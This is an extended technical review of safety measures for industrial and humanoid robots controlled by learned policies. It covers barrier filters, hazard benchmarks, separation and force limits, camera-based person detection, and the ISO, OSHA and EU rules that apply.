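*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a barrier filter to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A second model identifies the object in the scene most likely to be in the way. Depth cameras locate this object, and the software encloses it and the gripper in separate ellipsoids. The filter uses the distance between the ellipsoids as h. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, far less than the policy needs.

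The simulated test had 1,600 episodes, with obstacles either near the target or directly in the robot's path. When the policy could both move and turn the gripper, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because the robot knocked over fewer things that then blocked its way.

This is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the episodes still had a collision of some kind, even though the accompanying theorem rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in this step. For instance, to remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the object's centre, which could cut off a real handle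 or spout. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

On the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that when the filter steers the robot away from an obstacle, it can push the robot into positions that are rare in its training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

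A filter's action after rejecting a command matters a great deal. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, studied a robot that carries metal objects past a charged battery, which can short-circuit if an object bridges both terminals. The simulation ran 192 episodes in each setting and counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

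| Response to a rejected command | Task success | Episodes with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Make the smallest correction that meets a barrier condition | 46.9% | 14.1% |

Making the robot hold still reduced successes by two-thirds and was no safer than making it retreat. The smallest correction kept the robot working but left it near the terminals, where it soon got too close again. This is a problem for the usual kind of barrier filter, which changes the policy's command as little as possible. The filter in this experiment was approximate, so a more accurate one might do somewhat better, but a larger margin or a deliberate retreat seems more dependable.

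The filter in these runs received exact positions from the simulator. When Cao and colleagues added errors, a typical error of 10 mm in the size of the carried object raised the hazard rate to 12.0 per cent, while a 20 mm error in the position of the terminals raised it to 9.4 per cent. If the filter underestimates the object's size, it overestimates every distance. For the example cell, measuring each part after the robot has picked it up may therefore help more than mapping the bins more accurately.

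On a related test, two-thirds of the hazards occurred without the object touching anything. A collision monitor that reacted to contact left the hazard rate unchanged. With the monitor, 17 episodes that had previously succeeded failed, and two that had previously failed succeeded.

### Checks on what a task means

A distance filter treats a bottle of bleach and a bottle of water alike. Preventing the robot from pouring bleach into acid requires knowledge of what is in the bottles and why the combination is dangerous.

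With the HazardArena benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested whether learned policies use such knowledge. The benchmark pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that needs nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a stove or on a tray. A policy that does both can perform the movement but does not take the danger into account. The benchmark has 51 scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals and electricity. Chen and colleagues trained four models on demonstrations of safe tasks and tested them on ten pairs.

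As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. The strongest, π0, completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones. It reached the last stage before harm in 61 per cent of the dangerous runs, so many of its failures came from poor execution rather than caution. A more skilful model would presumably complete more of the dangerous tasks.

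The same thing happened on a real arm, with 100 trials of each instruction. The policy completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot starts a dangerous task, then returns to its resting position. Dangerous completions fell to 0.4 per cent, or two in 500 trials, while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. The completion rate for mixing cleaners fell from 17 to 1 per cent.

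That is an impressive result for a change in the training data, but two failures in 500 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.3 per cent. The new training examples also came from the same kind of paired scenarios as the tests. In simulation, most remaining failures involved pairs that look or sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Every dangerous task in the test came with a dangerous instruction, whereas in the example cell the instruction might always be "empty the bin", with the danger coming from a damaged battery among the parts.

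Chen and colleagues also tried a separate judge, a vision-language model that checks the scene and the instruction and can make the robot hold still. Averaged across the categories, it caught 77 per cent of dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. In a factory, the equivalent might be putting good parts into the scrap.

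Even a modest false-alarm rate causes many needless stops when most tasks are safe. Suppose the judge checks all 600 picks an hour in the example cell, and one pick in a thousand is dangerous. With the same error rates, it would stop the robot wrongly 60 times an hour and catch a real hazard about once every two hours, or roughly 130 false alarms for each hazard caught. If someone had to go to the door after every stop, the workers would have a strong reason to defeat the interlock. Checking once per bin would greatly reduce the alarms, but the judge might then miss a dangerous part lying under the others.

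### One safe model or several guardrails

The sharp drop in dangerous completions after training is an argument for building safety into the policy. A policy that recognizes hazards can plan around them from the start, with fewer abrupt corrections. More varied training data also helped in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, but it did not close the gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

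Kim and colleagues argue for separate modules, which they call guardrails, because no single mechanism covers every kind of failure. In their design, a decision gate examines the plan and can reject it, for example if it involves mixing two particular chemicals, or prompt the user to clarify. This gate is too slow to prevent a collision, so an action gate checks each motor command and enforces physical limits, though it cannot recognise the chemicals. A plant can also test and replace each module without retraining the policy.

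Like the two channels of a stopping circuit, the modules must not fail together. Two judges that each miss 23 per cent of the hazards would both miss about 5 per cent of them if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of models with similar training data may not be independent, and call for ways to measure how independent they are. A chemical sensor or a barcode reader is a more convincing second check because it does not depend on a model's interpretation of an image.

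Safety margins can also add up until the robot cannot do its task. Suppose the vision system, the planner and the filter each add a 10 cm margin to the sides of a bin 0.6 m wide. Together they take 30 cm from each side, which leaves the robot no room to reach in. Each margin may be reasonable on its own, so somebody has to set them jointly. Kim and colleagues propose that the modules exchange information about uncertainty, so that the robot keeps a large distance only where the risk is high.

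One example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while still holding the pan. A coordinated system could instead increase the clearance from 0.3 to 1.0 m, slow down and put the pan somewhere else. Stopping can also leave a hazard in place behind a fence. It is the right response to an open door, but if the robot stops while holding a hot part above a tray of solvent, the danger remains.

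The hardest objection concerns hazards that nobody specified. A filter needs a boundary and a judge needs at least a rough criterion for danger, and a warehouse could easily have detailed rules about collisions and none about bear repellent. A plant can treat every unfamiliar part as unsafe, just as the interlock treats every entry as unsafe. The robot then handles only parts on an approved list and sends everything else down a chute to a bin outside the fence. If 2 per cent of the picks in the example cell were unfamiliar, a worker would have to sort 12 parts an hour by hand, without opening the door. The plant loses some of the flexibility for which it bought a learned policy, and the system must still recognise the approved parts correctly.

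### What a fence and a filter must know

The door and the software checks need very different amounts of information, and this largely explains how they fail.

| | Interlocked door | Distance filter | Check on task meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must know | Whether the door is open, and the longest time the robot needs to stop | Where the robot, its load and every obstacle are, and how the arm responds to commands | What the objects are, what the task will do to them, and which results are dangerous |
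| Protects | People outside the fence | Anything with a defined boundary | Anything the check recognises as being at risk |
| Typical failure | A bypassed switch, a stuck contactor, or a restart with someone inside | A missed obstacle, a wrong distance, or too little braking | An unfamiliar hazard, or repeated false alarms |
| Effect of a new product | None, unless it is heavier, longer or likelier to fly out | New dimensions and margins | New examples, rules and tests |

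An engineer can test the door interlock by opening the door, but a safety filter that has missed an obstacle gives no sign of the error. Its computer works normally, its calculated safety margin h stays well above zero, and the first evidence may be the collision. Plants should therefore test filters with objects they are likely to miss, such as clear plastic or a part with a long thin handle, and record near misses as well as contacts.

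The filter's errors matter less if it protects only equipment and products. A plant can decide how many broken parts to accept in exchange for faster picking, and use the breakages to improve the filter. To protect against a fire or a toxic release, the plant should add something that does not depend on the robot's software, such as a sprinkler, a gas detector that shuts the cell down, or a wall between the two chemicals.

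Retraining the policy can also make an old filter worse. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) describes a learned filter that adapted to the current policy during use and made it safer. A version trained only in advance produced fewer safe runs than the policy did with no filter. A plant that updates its policy every week would therefore have to repeat the filter's tests weekly, but not the door's stopping test.

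## Robots that work without a fence

Some jobs put a person and a robot in the same space. A worker may fit cables into a bicycle frame while a robot holds it, or a robot may carry bins along an aisle that people also use. Without a fence, the plant has to stop the robot before it reaches anyone (speed and separation monitoring) or make sure that its touch does no harm (power and force limiting). ISO set out both methods in TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots. Parma and colleagues note that ISO 10218 now incorporates that specification.

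### Keeping a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and a safety controller slows or stops the robot so that it comes to rest before anyone can touch it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors for this purpose, lists the terms of the minimum distance, which add up to

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

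Here v_h is the person's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop, v_r the robot's speed and S_s the distance it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot, moving at 1 m/s, slows evenly to a stop in another 0.4 seconds. The person covers 0.8 m in that half-second. The robot covers 0.1 m before it starts to brake and 0.2 m while braking. With 0.2 m added for reach and measurement error, the minimum distance is 1.3 m.

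Without a fence, the safety distance is measured from the arm itself, so the calculation includes the robot's own movement. The calculation for a door leaves that movement out because it measures from the edge of the restricted space.

The controller can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how fast the robot may go at a given distance. For a robot that brakes with a constant deceleration a, the limit is

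v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C − Z)) − aT_r − v_h

The robot in this example brakes at 2.5 m/s², half as hard as the arm in the example cell, which gives these limits:

| Distance from robot to person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2.64 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.30 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

Many installations use a simpler scheme. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes one with three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops.

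Published distances can look much shorter than 1.3 m. *Proximity Perception* calculates 0.236 m for a UR10e arm with a top speed of 5 m/s, but leaves out the reach allowance and the error in the person's position. It also assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 50 mm. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in that time travels 250 mm, which would raise the result to about 0.44 m.

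The formula uses the robot's speed towards the person. A robot following a taught path past someone will normally continue past them, but a learned policy may turn the arm towards them with its next command. The designer should therefore use the arm's full speed, whatever its direction, plus any speed it could gain during the reaction time.

An unfenced robot also restarts differently from a fenced one. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that if sensors measure a person's position continuously, the robot can resume work once the person has moved far enough away. Nobody has to press a reset button, which saves a lot of time, but the sensors may not distinguish a worker crouching behind a bin from one who has left. The system has to treat every space it cannot observe as occupied, or it will repeat the mistaken restarts that kill people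 in fenced cells.

### Limiting the harm of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people while it is moving. It caps the force and pressure of the contact, with different limits for different parts of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Pressing it with a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k), and the impact supplies an energy of ½μv², where

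μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Setting the two energies equal gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The table applies this to the example arm, whose moving parts and load are equivalent to a mass of 40 kg. It uses a force limit of 280 newtons throughout, and the body values are illustrative.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Highest speed |
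|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.3 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.40 m/s |
| Hand held against a table | Cannot move away | 75 N/mm | 0.16 m/s |

A hand that is free to move can tolerate a hit from a faster robot because the impact pushes the hand aside. A hand trapped against a table has to absorb the full energy of the arm, and the motors can keep pressing after the impact. A designer therefore has to limit steady force as well as speed, and look for places where the arm could trap someone.

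According to *3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer*, a short trade article, designers usually set a robot's force-limited mode for a worker's arms and hands, and the robot must avoid touching the face, skull and forehead. A worker who bends over a part to inspect it puts their head near the gripper.

A sharp tool or part can rule out the method, because injury to the skin depends on pressure. Suppose the pressure limit is 2 newtons per square millimetre. A rounded pad that touches the skin over 100 mm² can press with 200 newtons. A sheet-metal edge 10 mm long and 0.2 mm wide touches 2 mm², so its limit is 4 newtons, less than half the weight of a 1 kg part. No arm could do useful work below that force, however gently it moved.

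A robot that picks mixed parts with a learned policy may hold any part at any angle, so the designer has to assume that it is holding the sharpest object in the bin with the edge facing outwards. The bins in the PhAIL benchmark, for instance, contained scissors. A plant could use force limiting with such a policy only if sharp objects were kept out of the bins or covered by the gripper.

The force limit itself can be independent of the policy if safety-rated sensors and electronics enforce it, but it makes the robot slower. The chest limit of 0.40 m/s is a fifth of the example arm's top speed. Collaborative robots often carry less as well, according to the trade publication MTDCNC.

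Engineers can combine the methods, an approach that *Safe physical HRI* develops. Separation monitoring alone would slow the robot in the earlier example to less than 0.40 m/s at distances below about 0.7 m and stop it at 0.36 m. With the methods combined, the robot can continue at 0.40 m/s if the chest is the most sensitive body part it could hit. This keeps the robot productive near people, but only with blunt tools and parts.

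### Cameras as virtual fences

Separation monitoring works only if the sensors detect the person. Light curtains and laser scanners monitor a line or a flat area. Newer systems monitor a whole volume with time-of-flight cameras, which measure how long light takes to return from each point. Several of these systems are safety-certified, and their makers' descriptions show what kind of evidence certifiers accepted.

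Veo sells a system called FreeMove, which it describes as certified to performance level d, Category 3. Each sensor has two imagers, and the system compares them pixel by pixel. Two computer boards process the data, and a separate safety processor checks them. This is much like the two-channel stopping circuit of an interlocked door. FreeMove also needs very little information about people. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif compare it with their own learned system and explain that FreeMove sorts what it measures into background, robot, and a single class for people and unknown objects. A crouching worker in unusual clothing is still an unknown object, so the robot stops, as it would for a trolley.

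Other certificates cover less or use different standards. The German sensor maker SICK has a time-of-flight camera at performance level c, according to Drives & Controls. Bermuth and colleagues note that ISO 10218 requires level d unless a detailed risk assessment justifies a lower one, so this camera would not normally be enough on its own. It makes more sense as an addition to a force-limited robot, where it can stop the robot when someone's head comes close. Sensory Robotics sells a system that slows an existing industrial robot as people approach. The system is certified under UL 1740, a US robot standard, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*. Even for conventional cameras, the rules are incomplete. DGUV notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 13855 mentions three-dimensional detection but does not specify how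 to position the detection zones.

Bermuth and colleagues wanted a system that could distinguish hands from heads, so that the robot could work close to a person's hands but stay well away from the head. Their robot lifted returned parcels onto a table for a worker to inspect, while five stereo cameras watched the worker. Three neural networks with different designs located the worker's joints. The software divided the space into 5 cm cubes and stopped the robot if the robot came too close to the cubes around the person.

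This last step is a simple fixed program that can run on a small hobby computer, and it also stops the robot if position data stop arriving. The safety function as a whole is still learned, because the program gets the person's position from the neural networks. If they miss someone but continue to send data, the robot keeps moving even though the fixed program works correctly.

To test the networks, the researchers labelled 1,100 images of ten people. Two of the networks missed 0.4 and 0.7 per cent of the people. The third found everyone, but 11 per cent of its detections were false. Merging all three located every joint to within 0.30 m. If the robot had instead stopped whenever the networks disagreed, it would have stopped in 21 per cent of the images.

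Bermuth and colleagues describe the result as 100 per cent reliability over a short time. That is accurate for their images, but many were taken a tenth of a second apart, so they are far from 1,100 independent trials. The test involved ten people, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with problems for up to 26 per cent of other workers. The researchers place their system in Category B, the most basic design, because it combines the three networks into a single channel and has few automatic tests. They acknowledge that they would need to demonstrate at least three years between dangerous failures to reach even the lowest acceptable reliability rating, and that a Category B design can't get beyond level b.

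The slowest network handled 6.2 frames a second, or one every 0.16 seconds. Adding that processing time to the reaction time in the earlier example lengthens the minimum distance by 0.42 m.

Other learned detectors have done worse. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculated a minimum distance of about 800 mm for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. According to Bermuth and colleagues, its detector found 91.5 per cent of the people in the danger zone and missed about one in twelve. The minimum distance protects only the people the detector finds. A camera produces many images a second, so the detector has more than one chance to find each person, but whatever hid the person in one image will often hide them in the next. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions reflections and dust as common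 problems in factories.

*Monitoring RAS operation*, university guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes how to measure separation with a neural network. The network draws one box around the robot and another around the operator in images from an overhead camera. In the example setup, the situation is classed as potentially hazardous if the boxes overlap and dangerous if the overlap exceeds 10 pixels. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, but the person may already be within reach by the time the boxes overlap, whereas the earlier formula gives a minimum separation of 1.3 m. The guidance also suggests discarding detections below a confidence threshold such as 80 per cent. This is unsuitable for a safety function, because a doubtful detection of a person is a good reason to stop. Wang and colleagues warn that nobody has certified the approach for industrial use and that it should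 not be the only safety system.

The chip maker NVIDIA markets learned detection more confidently. Its *Robot Safety* describes "functional safety AI agents" that watch people and robots through cameras mounted on the building. In the main example, cameras form a virtual fence around an autonomous forklift that loads trailers, and the forklift runs at full speed only when nobody is in the area. NVIDIA reports that this safety concept passed an inspection by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. That result is useful evidence about the design, but it is weaker than a certificate for a finished product at a stated performance level, and it does not show how often the cameras miss people.

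Until such evidence exists, a plant can let a learned detector slow the robot but never speed it up. The robot would run at full speed only if both a certified sensor and the learned detector found the area clear. If the detector misses someone, the certified sensor still stops the robot. Bermuth and colleagues similarly suggest adding their system to a robot that is already safe to touch, so that it avoids particular parts of the body. Running the detector this way would also build the long test record that certification needs.

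### Robots that move around

A fence cannot travel with a robot that carries bins across a factory, so the protected area has to move with the robot. The speed of the base also adds to the speed of the arm. If each moves at 1 m/s, the total can reach 2 m/s, which increases the minimum distance in the earlier table from 1.3 m to 2.64 m.

Few factory aisles have that much room. If a robot 0.6 m wide drives down the middle of a 3 m aisle while a person 0.5 m wide stands against the wall, the gap between them is 0.7 m. If the controller counts the robot's full speed, it has to slow the robot to 0.41 m/s. In a busy aisle, the robot would run at that speed for much of the day.

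The robot's own sensors also cannot detect a person around a corner or behind a rack. Cameras mounted on the building can warn the robot that someone is there, but it then depends on a radio link, so it should slow down when messages stop arriving.

Robots that balance on legs can also hurt people by falling. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company's humanoid, Digit, is about 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs about 160 pounds (1.75 m and 73 kg). If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 640 joules, eight times the kinetic energy of the example arm and its load at full speed. Digit's head could land 1.75 m from its feet and hit a person standing at the 1.3 m distance calculated earlier.

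Cutting the power may make a humanoid robot fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early design with the safety controller outside the robot, which fell over when communication failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling.

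The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested needed up to 1.3 seconds to make a controlled stop and reach a stable stand. With that stopping time, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an initial speed of 1 m/s, the minimum distance is 3.2 m. The robot may also fall towards the person if its balancing software fails during the stop, so a cautious designer would add its height, for a total of nearly 5 m.

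### Humanoids in factories

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting the committee's members about it. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoid standards that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control.

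The best-documented humanoid deployments of 2025 and 2026 ran inside barriers. Agility Robotics writes that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, because the robot's motion and stability could endanger people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports nine customer sites, including Schaeffler and Toyota plants, and more than 65,000 hours of operation. Agility's Johnson told McKinsey that every humanoid, not only Digit, currently has to work behind barriers. She is an authority on Digit, but her claim about competitors' robots needs other support.

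In September 2026 Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting is sensible for a machine that might fall because it lowers the centre of mass. The company plans to run person detection on an NVIDIA computer inside the robot. It acknowledges that it will have to measure how often the AI fails and watch for a decline in performance after deployment.

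Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a further safety layer from another company, FORT Robotics, which includes a hand-held stop control and systems that give the robot information its own sensors don't provide. The stop control does not rely on the robot's AI, but somebody has to notice the danger and press the button in time. Digit 5 should ship in 2027, about a year before ISO's planned publication.

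Boston Dynamics similarly lists "human detection and fenceless guarding" among the safety features of its humanoid, Atlas, which can lift 50 kg and reach 2.3 m. FOX 13 News' *Hyundai to send 25,000 Atlas robots to the US* reports that the robots should start work at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in 2028.

Digit's 65,000 hours behind barriers are good evidence about jams, falls and worn parts, but not about how reliably a later model will detect people. Even if Digit had worked among people all that time without a dangerous error, those hours would be only about 2 per cent of the 3 million needed to support performance level d by testing alone. Demonstrations add very little. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that polished demonstrations take place under ideal conditions and omit the rare, confusing situations that determine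 whether a robot is safe.

### Removing the fence or keeping it

Floor space is the most common argument for removing fences. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 m². A fence would also stop a humanoid from walking to wherever the work is, which is one of the main reasons to give it legs.

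The argument is weaker for an arm bolted to the floor. A fence around the full reach of the example arm, with its door 0.8 m from the restricted space, encloses about 14 m². A fixed monitored zone would have to extend 1.0 m beyond the restricted space on every side, including the 0.2 m allowance, making a circle 5 m across, or about 20 m². People could walk across the zone, which a fence would prevent, but the robot would stop or slow each time. In the simulation by Parma and colleagues described earlier, the standard form of separation monitoring kept the robot stopped or nearly stopped much of the time.

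Fenceless cells are also easier to rearrange for a new product, and workers can reach the robot without opening a door. Some jobs depend on this access. BMW Group reports that people and robots work side by side without a fence in door assembly at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Easy access also removes the temptation to defeat an interlock. If a learned policy needs help twice an hour, or 8,000 times a year, a fenced cell would lose 133 hours a year to stops and resets. A fenceless robot that resumes by itself could save most of that time.

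But the worker's safety on each of those 8,000 visits then depends on the sensors. They could miss a person on no more than one visit in 16 million if they are to fail less often than the example cell's door circuit fails dangerously. A certified depth camera may come close to this, but nobody has shown that a learned detector does.

Unlike any sensor, a fence also catches parts that the robot drops or throws, and it keeps out people who have no reason to be near the robot. We can't tell from the accident records which arrangement is safer overall because, as with the Ohio claims, nobody knows how many hours people spend near each kind of robot. Manufacturers tend to favor the arrangement that suits their products. Sensory Robotics promotes fenceless cells, while Fortress Safety, which makes guards and interlocks, maintains in *How Presence Sensing Devices can Protect Employees when Collaborating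 with Robots* that fixed guarding is here to stay.

For many jobs, a plant can limit the shared space to the area where people and robots meet. The robot in the example cell could work at full speed behind its fence and put parts on a turntable that carries them out to the worker. The worker gets quick access to the parts, and the learned policy never has to recognise a person. This arrangement doesn't work for a humanoid that has to walk among people, but its maker can still use the barriers of today's cells to gather evidence, by running the new detector while people walk past outside and recording everyone it misses.

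## What standards and law require

Most of the safety figures used so far, such as walking speeds and performance levels, come from standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Laws usually set goals and leave the technical detail to standards. Standards and laws both treat a learned policy much like a taught program if it only does the robot's task. European law becomes much stricter when a learned component also protects people.

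### The robot standard

ISO 10218 is a type-C standard, meaning it covers one kind of machine. For machines that follow it, ISO gives it precedence over the general machinery standards where they differ.

The 2025 edition of ISO's Part 2 requires the whole application to be assessed, so an integrator can't rely on an assessment of the arm alone when the task changes. It also has 22 pages of mandatory performance requirements for safety functions. Part 1 sorts robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

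Both parts now cover cybersecurity where it affects safety, which matters for a policy that receives updates over a network. They also include most of the earlier specification for collaborative robots. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe to touch with an empty gripper may not be safe when it holds a knife.

Neither part lists learned control among its main changes or has a clause on it. ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator, and an arm that runs a learned policy fits this definition. The integrator therefore has to assess the application's hazards and reduce the risks, just as with a taught program.

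It is less clear whether a policy counts as a "task program", since it consists of learned parameters rather than instructions. The sensible reading is that it does, because otherwise the assessment would omit the part of the application that determines where the arm goes.

ISO 10218 does not cover the mobility of robots on moving platforms, and ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that balance, is still a draft.

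### United States

OSHA has no standard specific to robotics. It lists R15.06, the US adoption of ISO 10218, as guidance and notes that such consensus standards are not OSHA regulations. OSHA still lists the 2012 edition, which adopted ISO's 2011 text. The Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's trade body, has since published R15.06-2025, which is based on the current ISO edition. A new cell should follow the 2025 edition.

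Three binding rules matter most for the example cell. The first is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can use a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows a practical way to reduce it. A plant that lets a policy move an unguarded arm near workers therefore can't defend itself on the grounds that no regulation mentions learned policies.

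The second rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires machine guarding that protects operators and other employees nearby. It allows electronic safety devices as well as barriers, so it doesn't require a fence. It applies whatever software controls the machine.

The third, 29 CFR 1910.147, is the lockout rule for servicing and maintenance. Under it, push buttons, selector switches and similar control devices do not count as energy-isolating devices. Opening the interlocked door of the example cell stops the robot but does not count as lockout.

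The lockout rule has an exception for minor servicing during normal production. The work must be routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the worker must have other effective protection. If the learned policy drops a part twice an hour, a plant could argue that picking up parts is routine. A worse policy would strengthen that argument while exposing workers more often. The plant would still have to provide effective protection, and personal keys would be much better evidence of that than the door switch alone.

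Some states run their own workplace-safety programmes. OSHA requires these to be at least as effective as the federal one, and they may be stricter.

### The European Machinery Regulation

The main law in the European Union is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must meet its essential health and safety requirements before they attach the CE marking and sell a machine or put it into service.

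Standards are voluntary, but if a machine conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. That presumption may not fully cover requirements on AI. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete in April, and the Commission planned to attach restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI.

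The Regulation requires guards for transmission parts, such as belts and gears, but allows either guards or protective devices for parts that do the machine's work, so it does not require a fence around every robot. At the April meeting, France objected that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine designers, would allow alternatives where guards are impractical. The group agreed that the draft needed to align better with the law.

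The main legal question for a learned component is whether it performs a safety function. The Regulation defines the term much as ISO does, so stopping the arm when a person approaches counts as a safety function, while picking parts out of a bin does not.

| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned policy that only picks parts behind the fence | The manufacturer, as part of the cell |
| Conventional safety controller or person detector, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body must take part |
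| Person detector with "self-evolving behaviour" that stops the robot | A notified body must take part |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. If the learned safety system is built into a machine, a notified body must assess that system but need not assess the rest of the machine.

The same software can be a safety function in one setup but not in another. A learned filter that stops the gripper from crushing cans is not a safety function if a burst can would harm nobody. The filter becomes a safety function if the plant removes the fence and relies on the filter to keep the arm away from people.

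### Duties for a policy that only does the task

A task policy doesn't need the compulsory outside assessment, but the rest of the Regulation still applies to it. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This requirement isn't limited to safety functions.

Safety-rated limits work well for enforcing the movement space, because they hold whatever the policy commands. The task is harder to enforce, since the policy could put a damaged battery into a tray of solvent without leaving its permitted space. A list of approved parts and a written definition of the task would help, but the Regulation doesn't specify how strictly a machine must enforce its task.

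Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it plans to do and why. A policy that plans 0.4 seconds ahead provides little to communicate. For a robot behind a fence, a display of the next part and a lamp showing whether the drives have power may be enough, but this too is open to interpretation.

Several requirements deal with changes after sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the ways the manufacturer intends. The control system must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. It must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety-related decisions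 and keep that data for one year.

In the example cell, the five-year log clearly covers the safety controller's software. The policy is not safety software if the guard works without it. But the Regulation also requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, and that wording may be broad enough to include the policy. Recording every policy version takes little effort, and after an accident the record would show which version was running.

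### Does a frozen policy evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning during use. That reading would exclude a policy that a factory trains and then runs for months with frozen parameters.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, acknowledges that most AI systems have fixed parameters once in use, but argues that what a system can do matters under the Regulation, not only when it learns. Cristal Standards (2025), which carries the same article, concludes that most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements.

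This broad reading fits the purpose of the law, because a detector that misses a crouching worker is no safer for having stopped learning. But it gives "evolving" a wider meaning than the word usually has, and testing companies have a commercial interest in more assessments. Regular retraining also makes it harder to distinguish fixed controllers from evolving ones. If a plant installs a new frozen policy every week, its controller changes over the year even though each policy is fixed.

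The answer determines whether the rules on task space and communication apply to a fenced task policy. It also determines whether a learned person detector requires the involvement of a notified body, so a manufacturer would be wise to plan for one.

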